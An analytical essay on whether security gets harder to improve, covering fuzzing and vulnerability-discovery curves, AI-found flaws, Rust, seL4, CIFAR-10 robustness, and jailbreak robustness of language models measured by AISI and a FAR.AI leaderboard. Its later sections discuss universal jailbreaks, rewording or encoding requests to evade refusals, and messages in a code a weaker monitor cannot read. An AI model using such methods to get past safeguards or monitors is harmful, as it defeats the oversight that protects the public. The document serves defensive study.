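Böhme and Falk give a similar example in which Google runs 2.5 million machines for a month, a hundred times its usual number, and finds five new critical bugs. After Google fixes them, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most five more. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with five million machines finds at least one at about 15% or less, which seems too low. If a hundred times as many machines find five more bugs, twice as many should find about 0.75 on average, which makes the chance of finding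 at least one roughly half.

### Few flaws found, but steady progress

Testing can still help even as it finds fewer and fewer flaws. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson argues that a program's failure rate, the chance that the next test makes it fail, falls roughly as K/t. Here t is the amount of testing so far, and K depends on the quality of the original code. Software that should run for 10,000 hours between failures therefore needs about 10,000 hours of testing.

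Suppose a program starts with N₀ bugs, and developers remove each one as soon as a test reveals it, so the failure rate only falls. Since the rate was higher in earlier tests than it is now, the number of bugs removed after t tests is at least t times the current rate. That number cannot exceed N₀, so the current rate is at most N₀/t. A program that began with 1,000 bugs should fail no more than once in 1,000 tests after a million of them. Anderson also argued that the rate stays close to a limit of this form over a wide range of t.

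In the halving example, the failure rate after N inputs is about 1.44/N. Doubling the testing finds only one more flaw, but it halves the chance that the next input hits a remaining flaw. The number of flaws found therefore grows logarithmically with testing, while the number of inputs an attacker has to try grows linearly, so testing improves security more than the falling rate of discovery suggests.

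Anderson used the same formula to argue that hiding a program's source code makes little difference in the long run. If hiding it makes every flaw seven times as hard to find, attackers need seven times as long, but the defenders' testing also removes fewer flaws, so the two effects cancel. The argument assumes both sides work without the code. A company whose staff can read it has an advantage over outsiders who can't.

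In an earlier article, Anderson was much gloomier about defence. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. A defender who tests for ten million hours a year will find about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the attacker's bug is still open. (Anderson's article gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his assumptions imply the lower figures, which make his point stronger.)

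These two examples lead to opposite conclusions about a defender with 10,000 times the attacker's resources. In the halving example, the attacker can expect to find only 0.00014 new flaws, while in Anderson's, the attacker almost certainly has one that the defender doesn't know about. The conclusions differ because Anderson assumed that all the bugs were equally rare, so two people searching the same program seldom find the same one.

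Real software seems to lie between the two. Böhme and Falk's data show large differences in difficulty among the flaws that a fuzzer can reach in hours or days. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 secret exploits for zero-days and estimated that outsiders would discover only about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. This low overlap suggests that there are a great many hard flaws beyond the easy ones, as Anderson assumed.

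Limiting what an intruder can reach and noticing intrusions early both help against software flaws nobody has found. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects to the common saying that attackers need one flaw while defenders have to be perfect, because it implies that finding and fixing bugs is a security team's only job and that anything short of perfection is worthless.

### Do old programs run out of flaws?

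If testing leaves fewer flaws to find, people should report fewer of them in old code as the years pass. Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* using OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the versions that introduced them. They then examined how often people reported the 87 that were already in the code at the start of the study.

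Reports of old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The decline was slow, since it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws. Only one of seven statistical models, a logarithmic one, predicted the reports well enough. It has the same general shape as Böhme and Falk's curve. According to this model, the interval between reports grew from about 20 days to about 42, and people had found roughly two-thirds of the old flaws by the end of the study. The two-thirds figure is uncertain because a logarithmic curve has no upper limit.

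Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking, because vulnerability reports don't record it. If half of the searchers had lost interest in OpenBSD's old code, the reports would have fallen in much the same way. The number of vulnerabilities found can depend heavily on effort. The Heartbleed flaw brought attention and money to the OpenSSL library in 2014, and its developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016.

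Other studies disagree about whether flaws run out. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. Ozment and Schechter note that he found no convincing decline in three of the four operating systems he examined, but that his data did not reliably show when each flaw had entered the code. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested for diminishing returns with 379 vulnerability reports from three projects. In two of them, Mozilla and Apache Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. This is evidence against each fix taking more people than the last, though the number of people is a poor measure of the hours they worked.

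Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. The number of vulnerabilities per line of code fell in both. But newly written code showed no steady improvement, so the programs became safer mainly because people repaired the code they already had. Part of the fall may not be real, because some flaws in the latest releases had not yet been found. Half of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities had lasted more than 477 days.

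Reports of old flaws probably become rarer as a program ages, but slowly enough that they can continue for decades if the program is popular. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, goes further and argues that the supply of undiscovered flaws is effectively unlimited. If few flaws remain, it makes sense to find them all or even buy them, as the security writer Dan Geer suggested. If there will always be more, Spring advises spending the money on faster patching and systems that can withstand an attack.

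Spring starts from Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Spring shows that a procedure for listing the insecure states of every program would solve Turing's problem, so no such procedure exists. Real computers have limited memory, but he thinks they still have far too many possible states to check. A phone with 4 gigabytes of memory has about 34 billion bits, so its memory has 2 to the power of 34 billion possible states.

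This rules out a tool that finds every flaw in every program, but any particular program could still have a finite number of flaws. One mistake can create billions of insecure states, and one patch can remove them all. Spring accepts that researchers can prove specific properties of specific programs. His advice about patching and resilience is still sound, because flaws that take decades to find are a lasting problem even if their number is finite.

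### New methods and AI

All these curves assume that testers keep using the same method. Suppose a program crashes only when a 32-bit number in the input has one particular value. A random number has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching it, but somebody who reads the code can see the value at once. A new method changes which flaws are easy to find, and these include some that the old method would almost never find. Böhme and Falk therefore advise developers to build smarter fuzzers instead of just adding machines.

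Language models can read code, and in the past two years their use has started a new curve of effort against flaws found. In May 2025 the researcher Sean Heelan described how OpenAI's o3 model had found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. A hundred runs over about 12,000 lines of code cost about $116. The answers were unreliable. When he gave the model a shorter extract containing a flaw he already knew about, it found the flaw in only 8 of 100 runs and reported flaws that weren't there in 28. In the US government contest that August, AI systems found and patched planted flaws at an average cost of about $152 per task.

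The results in 2026 were much larger. Anthropic reported in March that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. In April Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws found by a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Shi and colleagues had counted 1,630 vulnerabilities in Firefox over nine years, about 180 a year, though the two counts may not use the same standard.

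Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and reported several dozen findings. Each finding cost roughly $500 or less, not counting the work of checking it. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash the computer remotely. It had remained in OpenBSD, a system known for careful auditing, through nearly the whole period that Ozment and Schechter, and later Shi and colleagues, studied.

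Anthropic sells these models and so has an interest in impressive results, but Mozilla's fixes are independent evidence that many of the flaws were real. One would expect low prices when a method is new and nobody has yet used it to remove the easy flaws. They don't show how quickly the cost will rise when the same model searches the repaired code again. Mozilla argued that the number of defects is finite and that defenders may soon be able to find them all.

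Repair has not kept up everywhere. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Many had been found only weeks earlier, and people had to check each one before reporting it. Mozilla's paid staff could fix hundreds of flaws in one release, but many libraries depend on a few volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws at the end of January 2026 after receiving too many worthless reports written with AI. Hurried repairs may also produce more faulty patches.

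The delay is dangerous if attackers have similar models. Two groups using the same model will probably find many of the same flaws, so the overlap may no longer be as low as RAND measured. Attackers would then be more likely to know about each flaw that defenders find, which would make repairing it more valuable and leaving it unrepaired more dangerous.

### Removing a whole class of flaws

Developers can also remove or prevent many flaws without finding each one. Anderson suggested that if half of a product's security bugs were of one type, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) might remove them all. Memory-safe programming languages do something similar. In C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Rust, a newer language, rejects most such mistakes before the program runs and stops the program if it catches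 one later.

Google has been writing more and more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages. It reported in November 2025 that memory mistakes accounted for less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities that year, down from 76% in 2019. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not fall just because other flaws increased.

Google found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Android's Rust code, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's estimate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The ratio is uncertain because Google must be counting very differently from Ozment and Schechter, who counted only 6.6 reported vulnerabilities of all kinds per million lines in OpenBSD, which is mostly written in C. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time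 to find its flaws, but the difference is too large for age alone to explain.

Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. It estimated in 2024 that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, because people have already found and fixed many of its flaws. Writing new code in a different language therefore prevents flaws where they are most common, while ordinary repairs gradually remove flaws from the old code.

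Using Rust doesn't seem to have slowed Google's programmers down. They undid Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and spent 25% less time reviewing them. Learning the language and building the tools took years, but once a project has done this, each new line gets Rust's protection with little extra effort. Rust does not prevent other mistakes, such as forgetting to check whether a user has permission to open a file. Programmers can also turn off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe".

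### Proving that a program is correct

Anderson also suggested making the security-critical part of a system so small that people could find all its bugs. The best-known attempt is seL4, a kernel that does only the most basic work of an operating system, such as keeping programs out of each other's memory. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed its formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as its formal specification requires. The proof covers every possible input, so it rules out memory errors, crashes and endless loops in those lines.

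The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. About nine of the 20 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and the team expected a similar proof for another kernel to take about six. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144.

Verifying most existing software this way would take too much work to be practical. At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying a product the size of Windows 2000, which Anderson put at 35 million lines, would take about 44,000 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher. Daniel Matichuk and colleagues found in 2015 that a proof's length grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement it had to prove. Developers must also update the proof whenever they change the code.

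The 2009 proof held only if the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written machine instructions worked correctly. Researchers later extended it to the compiled program on some processors, and proved that the kernel can keep programs from altering or reading each other's data. But the proofs do not rule out leaks through timing or flaws in the programs that run on the kernel.

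A verified kernel can still limit the damage from those flaws. In a US military research programme, engineers installed seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter and on a small drone. They gave hired attackers full control of one isolated part of the drone's software. The attackers could crash that part but could not break out of it to reach the flight controls.

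## How fast do AI models become harder to attack?

The seL4 team could prove its kernel correct because it had an exact specification of what the kernel should do. Nobody has such a specification for recognising a cat or for refusing to help a terrorist, so researchers mostly judge an AI model's security by attacking it. Image classifiers have improved slowly on these tests, and each gain has required more computing power than the last. Some language models have become much harder to attack within months, while others have hardly improved.

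### Small changes to small pictures

The most studied test uses CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs on which adversarial training made membership inference easier. A model sorts each photograph into one of ten classes, such as cat, ship or truck. The attacker knows everything about the model and may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3%, which a person would usually not notice.

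Researchers normally run AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, on 10,000 test photographs. A model gets credit for a photograph only if it gives the right answer under all four. An ordinary classifier on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this test, gets about 95% of the unaltered photographs right and none of the altered ones. The best scores for defended models, by year of publication, are:

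| Year | Best score on altered photographs |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2022 | No improvement |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |
| 2025 to April 2026 | No improvement |

A fixed test also exposes defences that never worked. Four of the defences published in 2019 and 2020 score below 2%. AutoAttack can still overestimate how robust a model is. One model from 2024 scored 75.28% on it, which would be the record, but its score dropped to 73.10% when researchers used an attack better suited to its design.

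The record of 73.71% seems to have lasted until at least June 2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the same model first. This may show a loss of interest as much as a lack of progress, since *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 defended models on this leaderboard, the newest of them from 2024.

### The price of one more point

The record belongs to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who also measured how the score depends on effort, here meaning computing power. They trained more than 200 combinations of model and dataset, varying the size of the model and the number and quality of computer-generated training pictures. They then fitted a formula to the results:

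loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

Loss measures error on both altered and unaltered pictures. N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B and E are constants. Doubling the size of the model shrinks the first term by about 15%, and doubling the number of training pictures shrinks the second by about as much. Neither change reduces E, although better pictures lower it somewhat.

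The computing needed for training is proportional to N × D. If a developer splits it optimally between a larger model and more pictures, halving the part of the loss that computing can remove takes roughly 370 times as much computing. Bartoldson and colleagues also give a rule for converting loss into accuracy. We can use it with their constants to estimate how much more computing further gains would take for a developer who has their best generated pictures and starts with 10^21 arithmetic operations, slightly less than the record model used.

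| Points of accuracy gained | Computing needed, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 6 times |
| 3 | 18 times |
| 5 | 260 times |

These points come from an attack that takes less computing than AutoAttack and gives scores about one point higher, but the actual training runs give much the same result. One of the team's models scored 71.59% with as much computing as an earlier record holder used. The record model scored 73.71% with roughly seven times as much, judging by the sizes of the models and datasets. Each additional point therefore multiplied the computing needed by about 2.5.

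Better methods can save a lot of computing. The earlier record was 70.69%. The team beat it by 0.9 points with the same computing budget by training a model less than a third of the size on more pictures. According to the formula, achieving this gain through computing alone would have taken nearly twice the budget.

The formula also predicts a ceiling of about 84% with the generated pictures the team had, and about 90% with perfect ones (nearer 87% in another version of the formula). These ceilings are well below 100%, where any score would have to level off. Even with unlimited perfect pictures, matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024.

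### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of the ceiling came from the test itself. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 altered photographs. Three members of the team looked at these and classified about 64% correctly on average, although they did much better on the unaltered versions. If people classified all the other photographs correctly, their overall score would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

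The team judged that 727 of the altered photographs no longer fitted their labels. Some had become too unclear to recognise. In 39% of the 727, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class because the alterations had made the subject look like something else, such as a horse like a dog. The model's score counts these answers as errors even though they match what most people chose. Without the 727 photographs, the record model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

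The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. Three researchers who knew the dataset are a small sample, and the attack targeted the model, not them. Earlier research also found that attacks on more robust models produce pictures that fool people more often, so repeating the study with a better model would probably change the human score. But the study shows that some of the missing 26 points are unobtainable, and that the record is nearer to human performance than it looks.

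### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI, a British institute, has run the longest series of independent tests of language models. Its staff try to find universal jailbreaks before criminals do, and report them to the developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that they had found one in every system tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

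AI systems had become much harder to defeat, although a yes-or-no measure of whether they could be defeated showed no progress. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first and more than seven hours to defeat the second, about 40 times as long.

This is the most striking published figure for progress against jailbreaks, but it comes from one pair of models in one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI does not name the two systems, so they may come from different companies, in which case the gap does not measure one developer's progress over six months. The tasks also differed, because the expert only had to look up and exploit a publicly known weakness in the first system but had to develop a new attack for the second. If somebody published that attack and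 the developer did nothing, the next attacker might need only minutes.

Two measurements can't establish a trend either. If the time experts need for a jailbreak kept rising 40-fold every six months, it would exceed 11,000 hours a year later, and nobody has shown such an increase. AISI also didn't measure how much work the defenders did, so we can't calculate from its figures how much security improves for a given amount of effort.

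The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. It finds that attacks meant to draw out harmful answers have become harder, but that users can still sometimes get such answers by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

Expert hours may also become a worse measure of the effort an attacker needs. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That November it published a case study in which the testers' choice of attack strategy could undermine claims that a monitor was reliable.

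### Hours for biology, minutes for the rest

In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, said his team took about five hours to defeat one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes on other kinds of harmful request. Times for different companies' models varied almost as much, from about 30 minutes to five hours. He noted that this variation makes public claims about jailbreaks confusing, because a company can truthfully report a strong defence on the same day that users post offensive answers from the same model.

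Davies thinks the improvements came from effort and investment, and only slightly from models becoming more capable. Companies had added filters around their models and new kinds of safety training, mostly for a few dangerous subjects. The gap in robustness between those subjects and others supports him, because if capability produced robustness, the same model should have resisted attacks on both.

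His explanation doesn't show how much a given amount of effort improves security. Five hours is 30 times as long as 10 minutes, but the companies haven't published how much they spent on biology compared with everything else. Some subjects are also easier to defend. AISI suggests that developers can block more requests on subjects that few people have an innocent reason to ask about. For example, hardly anyone needs help making a virus more dangerous, but thousands of security engineers need to know how attackers break into computers.

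Davies expected attackers to improve too. Over the previous two years, his team had developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, and he believed the problem was far from solved.

### Four models in one week

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, attacked four leading models under the same conditions in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The group assembled its attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. It tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, which included biological weapons and hacking.

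| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Of four models on sale in the same week, the strongest ones cost at least 240 times as much to defeat as the weakest. AISI found a smaller difference, 40-fold, between two models released six months apart. The company that made a model is therefore a much better predictor of its security than its release date.

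Where the defences were weak, expertise greatly increased the share of attacks that were universal, from about 6% to 77% for Grok and from about 2% to 46% for Gemini. The experts mostly exploited the same weak subjects that the random search had already found.

Newer models were not always safer. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 but none in the newer Grok 4.5. However, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four fields, and more in total in the random search. This looks like the result of work on biology alone, much as Davies described.

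The two zeros are consistent with AISI's finding that every system it tested had a universal jailbreak, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, which are often the most powerful, while AISI's experts could spend hours looking for new attacks. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also scored zero, so this test is too easy to show whether their successors are any better. The prices cover only the use of FAR.AI's tools, not their development.

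FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. It argues that other companies could catch up without a scientific breakthrough, because every weakness FAR.AI found is of a known type that already has defences. If that is right, the companies with the least secure models could progress quickly for some time by copying existing defences. The leaders may progress more slowly because they have no one to copy.

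An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok, which is a simple case of displacement. Safeguards on the leading models therefore protect the public mainly where models with weaker safeguards lack the knowledge or skill to help. This protection may also be temporary, because anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its training to refuse and switch off any filters. AISI cites estimates that open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong safeguards on the leading models can still give governments and companies those months to prepare.

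### What stronger safeguards cost

The first prototype of Anthropic's filters withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts by outside testers, none of whom found a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic then built a milder version, which it described in early 2025. That February, it invited the public to attack a demonstration of this version, and four people got past all eight levels within about a week, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak.

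In January 2026 Anthropic described a stronger system that needed less computing. It wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests, while the 2025 version had increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It added roughly 1% to the computing required, down from 24%. Testers attacked it for about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. These figures are Anthropic's own. AISI announced its automated technique in February 2026.

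Checking in two stages saved compute. A simple detector reads signals the model already computes internally and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger filter. If the larger filter adds 20% to the compute for each conversation it examines, but examines only 5% of conversations, it adds 1% on average. The first stage can also be very sensitive, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

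This progress differs from the record on CIFAR-10, where each extra point more than doubles the computing required. Anthropic's engineers reduced both the computing needed and the number of wrongful refusals, while the defence seems to have become stronger. The gain came from a better design, as it did for the team that trained a smaller image classifier on more pictures. Nobody knows how many more such designs remain to be found.

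### Why the two records differ

Language models have probably improved faster partly because they are easier to defend. In the CIFAR-10 test, an image classifier has to pick the one correct class out of ten for every picture. A chatbot can refuse requests, and only a small share of those it receives are close to dangerous subjects. Its developers can also add filters, watch for repeated attempts, ban accounts and fix weaknesses after someone reports them, none of which the CIFAR-10 rules allow.

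The attacker in the CIFAR-10 test also has more information than a customer of a commercial chatbot, who sees only its answers. AutoAttack uses the model's internal calculations to work out which changes will do the most harm. AISI reports much less progress in protecting language models when attackers can access a model's internals, as they can with open-weight models.

The measures also differ. A CIFAR-10 score is the share of pictures a model still classifies correctly under a fixed attack, while AISI measured how long an expert needed to succeed. Nobody has kept a record of how much effort it takes to attack the image classifiers, so the two rates of progress can't be compared directly.

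### Has scale solved the problem?

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt argued that scale alone would not help prevent jailbreaks. Some researchers had hoped that jailbreaks would disappear as models became clever enough to recognize them. The paper gave two reasons why safety training fails.

The first is that developers train a model towards goals that can conflict. It should follow instructions and continue text plausibly, but also refuse to do harm. An attacker can word a request so that refusing would go against the other goals. A larger model trained the same way has the same conflict.

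Their second reason is that a model learns from a vast range of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. It may understand a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. Scaling up a model can make this worse. Some encoded requests that worked on GPT-4 failed on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not understand them.

Later evidence mostly supports them. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies described the trend as slightly positive but far too weak to explain a 40-fold change. This comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, because the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safeguards. If they do, capability alone explains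 even less of the variation.

The results for image classifiers support a similar conclusion. Larger models become more robust when developers train them on altered pictures, but this has a major drawback. Without that training, an ordinary classifier gets 95% of normal photographs right but every altered one wrong.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt also proposed that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since an attacker can otherwise use abilities that the safeguard lacks. AISI gives the example of an attacker and a model exchanging messages in a language or code that a weaker monitor can't interpret. But a safeguard doesn't have to be as large as the model or use as much compute. Anthropic's detector needs very little compute because it uses what the model has already computed about the conversation, including conversations that a small separate filter might not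 be able to interpret.

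## Does AI safety research have diminishing returns?

Nobody has measured the returns to AI safety research as a whole. The field includes work on deception, bias and the goals that models learn, as well as on making image classifiers and chatbots harder to attack. Economists have measured the returns to other kinds of research and found that they usually fall. The formal models of AI safety from late 2026 assume a rate of return, and most of the numbers behind it are guesses.

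### Eighteen times the researchers for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with the progress it produces. Its best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. The paper measures effort by an effective number of researchers, which is semiconductor firms' research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. In the working-paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), this number was 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971. Growth had not sped up, so each researcher was contributing about an eighteenth as much growth as in 1971.

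The factor of 18 depends on whose spending is counted. It ranges from 8 to 26 for different ways of adding up the industry, and is about 350 for Intel alone. Research productivity also fell for crop yields, cancer and heart disease. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting increase in economic growth, which suggests that researchers haven't made up for the decline by moving to new products when old ones become hard to improve.

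Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes the common objection that it is strange to expect a constant number of people to produce steady exponential growth. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling in 1971. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity rose more than 160,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

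The same choice arises for safety, but it has the opposite effect. If a team of constant size halves the risk of a disaster every year, its productivity is constant by Bloom and colleagues' measure, but the risk falls by fewer percentage points each year.

Research can also have diminishing returns because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. To test how much this matters, Bloom and colleagues assumed that useful effort grows with the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, which reduced the estimated fall in chip research productivity from 18-fold to about ninefold. Spreading the work over more years reduces duplication, but it doesn't help when the easy ideas have run out.

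### A model in which waiting works better than hiring

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published several papers in November 2026 that share one equation for safety research. It is set out in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). The hazard is the chance per month that people lose control of AI or that it fails catastrophically, and S is the stock of safety knowledge:

hazard = (danger from AI in use + danger from making it stronger) × e^(−S)

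Every 0.69 added to S halves the hazard, including the hazard of later and stronger models. Knowledge grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(share / 5%))

where the share is the fraction of a lab's computing that goes to safety research. At the normal share of 5%, a year of work adds 1.03 to S and multiplies later hazard by 0.36. Quadrupling the share to 20% makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. The table applies the formula to other combinations.

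| Share of computing for safety | Time | Later hazard, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 year | 0.36 |
| 20% | 1 year | 0.21 |
| 100% | 1 year | 0.06 |
| 5% | 2 years | 0.13 |
| 5% | 4 years | 0.016 |

Safety research has diminishing returns when a lab does more of it at once, since four years at 5% reduce the hazard far more than one year at 20%. Returns do not diminish as the years pass, because the tenth year of research cuts the remaining hazard by the same proportion as the first. This favours slowing AI development over rushing a safety programme, although AI already in use remains dangerous in the meantime.

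The constant yearly return depends on measuring effort as a share. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a 5% share provides four times as much computing power each year as it did the year before, yet adds the same amount of knowledge. If effort is measured in computing power instead, returns diminish steeply over time.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan assumed the square root and the two halves in the formula. As a result, a lab that sets aside no computing for safety still halves its later hazard every 16 months. Gan got the figure of 0.086 by fitting the model to a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group judged that developing AI at full speed, from systems that automate coding to systems that outperform top experts, would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, and that rules capping each company's risk would cut this to about 40%.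 Gan treated the rules as a 12-month pause and chose the rate of learning that gives 40%.

A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, and a 40% chance to 0.51. The second hazard is 0.37 times the first, so the claim that a year of research cuts later hazard to 0.36 of what it would otherwise be largely restates the forecasters' two judgments. Gan acknowledges this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), and writes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

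That paper also calculates what happens if Gan's fitted figure for research productivity is wrong. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and finish development within 30 months. The hazard from the most advanced AI would start at about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. At Gan's figure, with all computing devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17 months. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as that, the reduction takes more than 30 months and no policy can meet both goals. A workable plan needs somewhat higher productivity than this minimum, because the lab must also spend computing on development.

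The size of the benefit depends just as much on the assumed danger. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), moving computing power from customers to safety research early in development cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The total hazard drops by nearly half in both cases, as expected when knowledge reduces the hazard proportionally, but the policy prevents 24 percentage points of risk in the first case and 11 in the second.

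A more worrying possibility is that safety knowledge gets harder to find. At the normal share, Gan's formula halves the hazard every eight months, so five halvings take 40 months. But each halving might take twice as long as the one before, just as a fuzzer may need twice as many machines to find each further flaw. Five halvings would then take 248 months, more than 20 years. The two versions are identical for the first eight months, so we could not tell from early success which one was right.

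### Can repairs catch up with attacks?

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) model individual attacks instead of a stock of knowledge. In each round, testers find some of the attacks that still work and developers repair them. Defenders will eventually block every attack if the number of possible attacks is finite, each has at least some fixed chance of being found per round, and every repair works and lasts.

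The time needed to block every attack depends on how many attacks each repair blocks. Suppose a tester tries one of 1,000 possible attacks at random each round and blocks it if it still works. Blocking all of them takes about 7,500 rounds on average. The first half take about 700 rounds, while the last one takes 1,000, because the tester keeps trying attacks that no longer work. If the attacks instead fall into ten families of 100 and each repair blocks a whole family, the job takes about 29 rounds, although returns still diminish as more families are blocked.

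The result changes if the set of attacks keeps growing, for example because models accept longer conversations or gain access to new tools. If each round adds two attacks and developers repair the oldest one still open, they eventually repair every attack, but the number of open attacks grows by one each round, so the models are always vulnerable. After 500 rounds, developers have repaired the first 500 attacks, and another 500 are open.

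Software patches often fail, and defences for AI models often make other weaknesses worse, so the assumption that repairs work and last is optimistic. Majumdar and Chavan show that incomplete repairs only slow the process down if they leave earlier protection intact. Repairs that undo earlier protection are a bigger problem, because the proof does not cover them.

Defenders may not need to block everything if attackers care about cost. Majumdar and Chavan therefore add a Stackelberg game, in which the defender chooses how much to invest and the attacker responds. Multiply the rate at which defenders find flaws by the rate at which they repair break-ins. Once the product reaches a threshold, attacking no longer pays. The threshold rises with the attacker's gain and skill and falls with the cost of searching. Below it, the chance of a break-in is

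1 − √(product / threshold)

Raising effort from zero to a quarter of the threshold lowers the chance of a break-in by 50 percentage points. The next three quarters lower it by 21, 16 and 13 points. A defender may sensibly stop before the threshold if the remaining effort costs more than the break-ins it would prevent. No one has estimated these rates for a real AI system, so the formula shows how returns might behave but not how close any company is to the threshold.

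### Safety scores that rise without safety research

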